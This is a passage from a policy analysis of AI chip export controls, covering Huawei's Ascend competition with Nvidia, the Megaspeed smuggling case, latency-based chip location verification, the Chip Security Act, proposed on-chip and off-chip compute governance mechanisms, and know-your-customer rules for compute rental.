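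Sacks's warning was also premature. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips in December 2025 and couldn't meet demand at home. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. Washington planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300s in 2025, which together had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made that year.

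Huawei could still export a small number of chips for political reasons before it has met demand at home. A shipment of 50,000 Ascend 950s would use about 3% of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. That would be far too little for frontier training, but enough to run many copies of DeepSeek's models for a government that wanted its own service. DeepSeek's published Ascend code would make it easier to offer the chips and models together.

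The argument for selling is stronger in these countries than in China. Their governments are less likely to block Nvidia, and many of their buyers have small budgets, so porting costs matter more to them. American licensing can undo this advantage. ITIF objected that the Biden administration's diffusion rule would push customers in about 120 countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration's new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

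ByteDance and Alibaba use large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers. Chips sold to win over a third country can therefore end up being used by a Chinese developer. Looser licensing would help Nvidia keep these markets, but also make it easier for Chinese companies to rent the chips there.

### Evidence that would support or weaken the argument

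ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in 2026, while many other Chinese developers did not. If the companies with more Nvidia chips now order fewer Ascends, or let the Ascend versions of their models fall behind, advocates of selling the chips are right that sales slow the move away from CUDA. If DeepSeek gets its H200s and still releases its next major model for Nvidia and Ascend on the same day, access to Nvidia's chips has made little difference.

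If Huawei had to cut prices on its Ascend chips or hold unsold stock while Beijing or Washington kept Nvidia out, a lack of customers would be limiting its sales, and Huawei could win each sale Nvidia lost. Rising prices and long waits for Ascend chips would mean that supply was still the limit.

Prices could also show how much CUDA is worth to Chinese buyers, once they can get enough Nvidia and Ascend chips. DeepSeek's figures suggest that an Nvidia card processes new input three times as fast as an Ascend card. If companies paid five times as much for the Nvidia card, after allowing for power and other running costs, CUDA would probably account for part of the premium that speed doesn't explain. Prices can't be used this way while chips are scarce and two governments restrict purchases.

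A Chinese concession in return for a continued supply of chips would be evidence that the sales give the US leverage. No such concession is apparent so far, and a government that leaves hundreds of thousands of H200s in storage is hard to threaten with a cut-off.

When a third country buys Huawei's Ascend chips, its reasons matter more than the sale itself. If it bought them after waiting months for an American licence, that supports ITIF's complaint about strict controls. If it could have had Nvidia's chips promptly and still chose Huawei's, CUDA does less to keep customers than the advocates believe, and easier licensing would not have kept this one.

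## Tracking the location of chips from several vendors

A chip that Nvidia sells legally to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia can later be shipped to China. Regulators hope to catch this diversion through location verification. Inspectors can count chips of any brand, but a chip can help verify its own location only if its designer built in that capability. Additional vendors therefore affect chip-based verification much more than physical inspection.

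### Megaspeed and the smuggling estimates

Nvidia often sells its chips to computer manufacturers instead of delivering them to the building where they will run. The manufacturers add other companies' components and supply finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang gave this explanation to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Each extra sale is another chance to divert a server without Nvidia's knowledge.

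The most prominent dispute concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in May 2025 US Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped supplying the company in June. Nvidia says it did so voluntarily. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Commerce had also not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, its formal notice that a company needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

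Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he now admits that smuggling happens. He testified at a Senate hearing, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," two days after making a similar admission under oath to House lawmakers.

Jensen Huang has not admitted that Megaspeed diverted anything. He told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to the company after inspecting its data centres, where "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his earlier House interview, he could not say why Nvidia stopped or how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

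On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to a case they had opened in March against a co-founder of an American server maker and one of its sales managers. They allege that Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia GPUs to China and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives.

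No court has yet decided whether Megaspeed's servers went to China. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). It is well established that Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed, that the government was investigating by May 2025, and that Nvidia then stopped those sales.

It is less clear what the government told Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every "is informed" letter it has sent since January 2025. His committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

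According to *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026), the servers in the criminal case were worth about $2.5 billion and reportedly contained H200s and the newer B200s. At an illustrative $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, they would hold about 62,000 GPUs. These would have the computing power of about 62,000 H100s if all were H200s, or about 140,000 if all were B200s.

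Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so this one alleged scheme could account for a tenth to a fifth of it. Some of the servers may not have reached China or may have arrived in 2026, which would make the share smaller. Still, discovering or disproving a few schemes of this size would change the estimate considerably, which helps explain why Epoch AI's range is so wide.

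### How a delay limits a distance

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key to confirm which chip's key produced the reply. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance.

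The server also measures the time *t* between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows for at most 150 km of distance.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Light would need 2 × 2,600 / 300 ≈ 17.3 milliseconds to travel there and back, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. Ruling out other parts of China takes a stricter limit of about 13 milliseconds, because the island province of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip in a Singapore data centre should easily meet that limit.

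A smuggler can't defeat the check by leaving a computer in Singapore to forward each challenge to Shenzhen, because the challenge and the reply still have to travel between the two cities.

A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely follow the shortest route, network equipment delays messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 750 km to the maximum distance. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of Singapore, a range that includes Shenzhen and Beijing. Either a smuggler or an honest owner with a poor connection could produce that result.

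The speed of light sets a minimum time for a reply, but anyone can add delay, so the server should send many challenges and use the quickest reply. One fast reply is enough to show that the chip was close enough to the server that day. If every reply over several weeks is slow, a regulator has reason to send an inspector but still has no proof of smuggling.

The method works less well near China's borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about a millisecond, leaving almost no time to sign the challenge. A location check also can't show who is using the chip. If a company in Malaysia rents its GPUs to a Chinese developer over the internet, the GPUs will pass every check.

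### What each vendor has to provide

The hardest requirement to meet is that the chip's owner can't extract its private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as the main security problem. A smuggler with the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

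The chip also needs firmware (built-in control software) that signs challenges quickly and that the owner can't replace with a rigged version. Finally, it needs a network path to the server. Data centres often keep accelerators off the open internet, so the operator has to let the challenges and replies through.

Nvidia has already deployed much of this. Its recent data-centre GPUs carry a unique key from the factory and can sign statements about their own state. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Reuters reported at the time that the software estimates location from the delay of messages to Nvidia's servers.

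Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, so it was of little use against smugglers, who would not install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, according to Faisal. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not a front company that buys servers without claiming to be a cloud provider.

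AMD, Google and Amazon have some of the technology needed to track location, which they developed for other purposes. AMD's server processors can sign statements about the software they are running. Google fits its servers with a security chip called Titan, and Amazon uses its Nitro hardware to establish what its cloud servers are running. But a system that identifies the server doesn't necessarily locate the accelerators inside it. A smuggler could move them to another machine and leave the original server in place to respond to the location checks. A reliable check needs a protected key in the accelerator itself, or a way to detect that someone has removed the accelerator from its server.

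Chips that companies make for their own use need location tracking less, but AMD's chips and the TPUs that Google sells to outside customers need the same kind of tracking as Nvidia's. A start-up selling its first accelerator might have to develop the whole tracking system from scratch, at a much higher cost per chip than Nvidia would pay.

### Inspections and declarations

Physical inspections work for every brand of chip and need no new hardware. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart judge that this could begin immediately, whereas remote checks would require new chips or an added processor, and probably better protection against tampering.

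An auditor doesn't have to examine every machine. Suppose a company has declared 10,000 servers but secretly sent 500 of them, or 5%, to China. If the auditor picks 60 from the list at random and asks to see each one, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Auditing a sample only works if the auditor chooses it and the owner has no time to prepare. With a week's warning, the owner could borrow servers to fill the gaps or move serial-number labels onto other machines. The auditor must also be able to open any box. Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed apparently raised suspicions without settling them, because a supplier can stop selling to a reluctant customer but can't search its premises. A government could make full access a condition of the export licence.

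Inspections become expensive when chips are spread over hundreds of sites in dozens of countries. Checking chips remotely, by sending one challenge a day to each of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, would take only about 230 messages per second. Remote checks can therefore clear most chips, and inspectors can concentrate on those that don't reply quickly enough.

The cheapest method is to have owners declare where their chips are. This works for any brand of chip and gives inspectors a list to check. Declarations are weak evidence on their own, since a front company that lies to get servers will presumably also lie about where they are. They are useful mainly because a false declaration can make a later prosecution easier.

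### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use at least one of these methods. As introduced in May 2025, the bill covered chips from any vendor that fell within the export-control categories based on processing performance, along with computers containing those chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version requires a mechanism that can reliably verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has gone illegally to a prohibited destination. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department decides which methods count. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America,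 2026) lists the options as inspections, declarations by companies, and location signals that a GPU sends when it comes online.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is reasonable, since an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

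| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce must finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | – | Up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be mandatory until December 2027, and stronger ones until December 2030. These are maximum periods, so Commerce could move faster. The basic checks would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips already installed abroad would not be covered until they moved or changed hands.

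The reporting duty handles slow replies sensibly. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, after a reasonable time for repairs. BIS could then start asking questions without proof that the chip was in China. The duty would also produce false alarms. If a vendor tracked a million chips abroad and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons each month, BIS would receive 1,000 reports a month from that vendor alone. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman would require Commerce to do so, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

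The act is in the same defence-bill package as the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. In early December the act was not yet law, and Congress could still change the deadlines in the final text.

### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that although Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

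Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which supports his account, because the requirement would be odd if the software could not track chips at all. The association's word "untested" may still be fair as a description of how well the software resists an owner who tries to deceive it.

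The association also represents many other companies. A requirement that Nvidia can meet with software it already has may be much harder to meet for a smaller designer whose accelerators lack a protected key. The bill accepts audits, so such a designer would not have to redesign its chip before exporting it. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

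### One tracking rule for many brands

With several vendors, a regulator has more systems to certify. Each designer stores its keys differently, writes its own firmware and changes both from one generation of chips to the next. Suppose that every design has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets an owner fake its location. With one design, the chance of such a flaw is 10%. With five independent designs, the chance that at least one has it is

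1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Hardware diversity also limits the damage from a security flaw, because a flaw in AMD's tracking system would not affect the tracking of Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia made every accelerator, a single stolen method could defeat tracking everywhere. But smugglers can choose what they buy, and they will look for the brand with the weakest location check.

If only Nvidia's chips had location checks, AMD's would become more attractive to smugglers. Portable software makes switching brands easier, since a Chinese developer whose model already runs on AMD's chips can use smuggled ones without much extra work.

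However, the amount that smugglers could shift is limited. Suppose they wanted to move 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, an illustrative figure consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. At the late-2025 rate, that would be about 2.5% of Nvidia's shipments but a third of AMD's. AMD would almost certainly notice if a third of its chips went to unfamiliar buyers. TPUs would be even harder to divert unnoticed while Google sells them as whole systems to a few customers.

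The duty to track chips' location should start on the same day for every exporter of covered chips, as it would under the Chip Security Act. But exporters could meet it in different ways. If Commerce accepted a yearly audit for AMD's chips and required frequent remote checks for Nvidia's, smugglers would still have a reason to prefer AMD's. The methods can use different technology, but they need to be about equally hard to cheat.

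With a common standard, one network of servers could check the location of all brands of chip, because the challenge, the signature and the timing are much the same for each. Commerce could set the format of the reply, the maximum signing time and the tests that a chip's key storage has to pass. Each vendor would still have to protect its own keys, but a new designer wouldn't need its own servers around the world. Server makers could instead add a separate tracking processor beside the accelerators. This would work with any brand, as long as removing the accelerators always set off an alarm.

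A shared network would also reduce a conflict of interest. When Nvidia runs the servers, it checks its own customers and may lose sales if it finds a problem. Its chief executive denied for years that there was evidence of diversion. An independent operator, or a government auditor with access to the raw results, would have less reason to overlook suspicious ones.

No American tracking standard will cover Huawei's Ascend chips unless Huawei agrees to it. This hardly matters for export enforcement, because Ascend chips in China haven't been smuggled there. It matters more in third countries, where a government that dislikes American audits of its data centres could see the lack of US tracking as a reason to buy Ascend chips, though Huawei still has few to spare.

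Tracking chips would also matter if the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, because each would want to know where the other's chips were. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording chips at a known starting point, such as the factory, and monitoring them from then on. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would have to start tracking Ascend chips at SMIC, which they could enter only with Beijing's consent.

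## Limits on use built into chips

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. Several proposals would use hardware to report or limit the computation too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Most of the mechanisms that would be built into the chip are rated as requiring R&D or speculative. These mechanisms also require more from chip designers than an export rule does.

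### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unused licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password for a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its owner gets another licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for a chip that needs a licence to keep running. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns it. The chip checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds to a stored allowance of operations. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence cannot be reused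 because each request contains a different number. The chip stops by default because an owner could shield it from an "off" signal.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of these checks in each chip, each controlling a small but essential function, so that defeating a few of them would achieve nothing. Ten thousand checks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

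An H100 at peak speed performs about 8.6 × 10^19 16-bit operations a day, so a licence for 6 × 10^20 operations would last a week. If the issuer stopped renewing licences for a site with 10,000 H100s, the site could still perform up to 6 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of xAI's Grok 4 training run. Smuggled chips would lose any remaining allowance, because it resets to zero when a chip loses power.

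The same licence would last only three days on Google's faster TPUv7, so the issuer would have to set a different amount for each model of chip, which is easy. Every designer would also have the harder task of fitting the blocks into its own layout and letting someone check that no calculation can avoid them. Ansari puts hardware off-switches in the "requires R&D" group.

Adding licensing through firmware would be quicker. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they verify their firmware, block rollbacks to older versions and have secure permanent memory. The H100 appeared to meet all three conditions. But chips with these protections accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so Nvidia could not add licensing to AMD's or Google's chips.

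### Caps on the links between chips

A cap on links would hinder training much more than inference, because training depends on a constant exchange of data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but would be inadequate for training gradients.

Ansari mentions a limit of 1 gigabyte per second on communication outside an approved group of chips, an idea that goes back to a US government request for comments. Suppose a group of 128 chips shares this limit while training a model with 400 billion weights alongside other such groups. At two bytes per weight, the gradients come to 800 gigabytes and take 800 seconds to send. If the groups exchange them after every 30-second training step, the chips spend less than 4% of their time computing. The same connection could carry more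 than 100 million tokens of text per second.

The cap loses most of its effect if the groups exchange results less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips in this example would be busy 79% of the time. Rare exchanges can make training less effective, but start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections. One, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow other scientific computing, and calls on-chip caps speculative.

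A limit of 128 chips would also affect vendors unequally. Google connects thousands of TPUs in a grid, which the cap would break up, while Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would fit inside it. 128 TPUv7s also have as much peak computing power as about 300 H100s. A fairer rule would limit the computing power of each group of connected chips, however many it contains. Regulators could also cap the network equipment outside the chips, which Ansari considers a near-term option. That equipment mostly follows common standards, unlike the fast links inside a group.

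### Counting operations

*Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that a licence must use a unit the hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time. Operations are the natural choice for limits on training. The H100 already has counters for them, but Nvidia designed these for debugging. Ansari thinks they would be the cheapest option and the weakest against a dishonest owner. Tamper-resistant counters still require R&D.

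If each chip keeps only a running total of operations, combining the totals from many chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) solves this by keeping a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. Each chip sends its list along with its results, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry. A list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes, but in a cluster with chips from different vendors, every vendor would need to use the same format.

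A developer could also stop just below the limit and bring the partly trained model back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose delaying any outside data that no auditor has approved. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

Counts from different brands are not directly comparable either. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double the raw count over the same running time. Regulators can correct for this by weighting operations by bit length, as total processing performance does, but weighting does not correct for chips doing the same calculation in different ways. Huang's port of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to AMD's MI250 used 8-bit integer instructions to multiply 4-bit numbers. A weighted count would give each of these multiplications twice the value of a 4-bit operation, and a counter for floating-point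 operations alone would miss them. Chips with little memory may also calculate some results twice to avoid storing them, which raises the count without improving the model.

Regulators could avoid these problems by estimating training compute as six operations per weight per token, which gives the same result on every chip. They would then have to trust the developer's figures for the model's size and the amount of training data, or find a way to check them.

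### Proving which code ran

Attestation of code offers such a check. When a machine starts, secure boot lets it load only approved firmware. The machine then calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each program and dataset it loads, and signs the record with keys protected by its hardware. An auditor with copies of the same files can calculate their hashes and compare them with the record. The result is a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing such records in 2025.

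A developer with a certificate for one workload can still run others without certificates. A regulator could close this gap by renewing a chip's licence only after receiving certificates for all the chip's recent work.

Attestation is already less tied to Nvidia than the other on-chip features. It usually relies on confidential computing, which protects a program and its data from the machine's operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. In April 2025, Nvidia's version could not yet cover a job spread over many machines, such as a frontier training run. Ansari rates attestation that regulators could rely on as "requires R&D".

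Chip security technology has a mixed record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues write that chip companies often prioritize speed over security, and that new firmware can fix some flaws but not those in the silicon. Replacing 4 million H100s because of a silicon flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Ansari argues that protection can still be useful if breaking it costs a company more than complying, and if a government that breaks it leaves traces that inspectors can find.

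Inspectors also have to trust the chip's maker. An American inspector who receives a certificate from an Ascend chip has to believe that Huawei didn't build in a way to forge it, and a Chinese inspector has to believe the same of Nvidia.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the checking on a small, separate guarantee processor next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going in or out would pass through this processor. It could certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train without revealing the exact number. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run that has no licence. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator.

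The rules can change because the guarantee processor runs updatable firmware. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep their chips working. Several parties could each hold a signing key, so no government could change the rules alone.

How far one design could serve several brands depends on where the guarantee processor goes:

- On the accelerator's own die, it would be hardest to bypass, but each designer would need years to add it.
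- In the network card, it could treat the accelerator as a black box. Amazon already puts its own network cards in Nvidia racks, so the part is replaceable. But the card doesn't see traffic that stays on the fast links inside a rack.
- In the high-bandwidth memory, it would be close to the data, and Petrie and Aarne expect the design to transfer between accelerators more easily. Today's memory has little or no processing ability of its own, though Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some.

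The memory option deserves more attention in a market with many chip designers, because a regulator would need to deal with only three main memory makers. But it would not cover Huawei's chips once China's CXMT can supply enough memory for them.

The enclosure is hard to standardise because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip and fit each vendor's servers. A box around a whole rack would be easier to adapt to different brands, but someone would have to open it more often for repairs. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a box with 72 of them would have a 98% chance of needing repair that year. Spare accelerators would help in Nvidia's racks, but in Google's grid a dead chip also disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

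In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version of these limits for existing chips in under two years. By April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne propose a $10 million to $100 million development project, which is little compared with the price of the chips to be monitored.

### Monitors outside the chip

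Inspectors could monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, rather than its accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that does this. The device removes places where an operator could hide messages, such as the timing of data packets, and records a hash of everything that passes through. The operator stores the full data, and an inspector can later pick some of the hashes and have a secure facility repeat the calculations behind them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 records would reveal it with 96% probability.

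The device is designed to work with standard Ethernet, so one design could monitor a site using Nvidia GPUs, TPUs or Ascends. It couldn't prevent secret training, but it would make the resulting model hard to move out through the monitored cables. The device hasn't been built yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

When the inspectors repeat a calculation, rounding can make correct results differ slightly between types of chip, so the secure facility needs chips of the same type as the original or a rule for acceptable differences. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that simulating an unfamiliar chip on other hardware could cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

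Power use can also reveal training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A monitor then flagged any current that looked different from this recording. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

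This is a promising result from a single GPU running a very small model. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many GPUs at once. The method should work on other brands, since it learns what is normal from the chip it monitors, but inspectors would need new recordings for each type of chip and each kind of permitted work. Kimpson also cites a study that identified training with 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU, but it used Nvidia's own monitoring software, which doesn't run on other companies' chips.

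The table combines Ansari's ratings with what each mechanism would require from chip designers. Ansari did not rate Cankaya and colleagues' device.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Work for each chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | New circuits, or new firmware for some existing chips |
| Caps on links | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it | New link controls, or none if the cap is outside |
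| Operation counters | Requires R&D | Protected counters and a common unit |
| Attestation of code | Requires R&D for use by regulators | Protected keys and signed firmware |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Depends on where it goes |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work | None, but inspectors need data on each chip |

### Waiting for old chips to go

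Adding a circuit to new chips does not change the chips already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add built-in features to all leading accelerators. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work began now, that point would come between mid-2030 and late 2034.

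Delays by one vendor add to this. Suppose vendor A's chips provide 75% of all computing power and vendor B's provide 25%, and these shares stay fixed. A puts a licensing circuit in every chip it sells from the start of 2028, and B does the same two years later. In the first case below, total computing power is constant and owners replace the oldest quarter of each vendor's chips every year. In the second, nobody retires any chips and the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

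| End of year | Covered, constant total | Covered, growing total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 19% | 45% |
| 2029 | 38% | 63% |
| 2030 | 63% | 85% |
| 2031 | 88% | 94% |
| 2032 | 94% | 98% |

In the first case, three-quarters of A's chips and one-quarter of B's have the circuit in 2030, so coverage is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% ≈ 63%. Growth makes the percentages much higher but also increases the amount of computing power without the circuit. By the end of 2029, total computing power in the second case is 6.25 times its starting level. B's chips provide a quarter of that, which is more than the whole world had when A began, and none of them have the circuit.

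Assuming fixed shares is also optimistic, because buyers who dislike the circuit could switch to B during the two-year gap, and portable software would make switching cheaper. Firmware updates and outside monitors could cover some installed chips sooner, which is a good reason to develop them first, even if built-in circuits would be more secure.

Ansari warns that governments may run out of time to impose these features, because they can do so only while a few friendly countries make the advanced chips. That leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are rough guesses, but 2032 falls in the middle of Petrie and Aarne's range.

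### The H20 dispute and the case for a common rule

Nvidia's experience in China suggests how customers might react. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Washington had just agreed to let it sell to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips.

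Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post days later that Nvidia's chips did not and should never have backdoors or kill switches. He argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a target, and that it was quite different from optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia has since made its monitoring software mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States, but reporting a chip's location is much less intrusive than switching the chip off.

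The commercial objection doesn't depend on whether the H20 had a backdoor. A buyer who thinks there is a 2% chance each year that Washington will stop renewing licences must plan for about an 8% chance of losing the use of the chips within four years. If another company sells an equally good chip without the circuit, Nvidia has to offer a discount or lose the sale.

A common mandate would remove this disadvantage among American vendors. If AMD and Google had to include the same circuit from the same date, a buyer could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to either company. The mandate could also cover the foreign designers that US export rules already reach. As with location tracking, small designers would pay more per chip than Nvidia.

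The argument fails for Huawei, which would have no duty to add an American off-switch and could advertise that its chips lack one. For now, Huawei has too few chips to take many customers from Nvidia abroad. In China, the government could forbid chips with the circuit. It has already left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so a mandate for exported chips could amount to a ban on selling them to China. Some American officials might welcome that, but it would give the US government no control over how Chinese developers use their chips.

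Other countries might accept limits if they had a say in them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agreement under which only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. That offer becomes less attractive as Huawei's output grows. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder form of licensing, in which a country issues licences for its own chips and foreign inspectors can see every request but can't refuse any. This would deal with the fear of a foreign kill switch, and Beijing could apply it to Ascend chips without letting Washington turn them off.

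## Customer checks in a fragmented compute rental market

Location checks and built-in limits apply to the chip itself, but they don't identify who is renting it over the internet. Often only the cloud provider knows who the user is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to make use of that knowledge.

Until November 2026, US export law did not restrict most of these rentals. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The first AI chip controls, in 2022, did not change this. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s even though it couldn't buy any.

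### How customer checks work

Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) rules to detect money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying them to AI. They argued that renting out compute gives a government finer control than selling hardware does, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or suspend the account.

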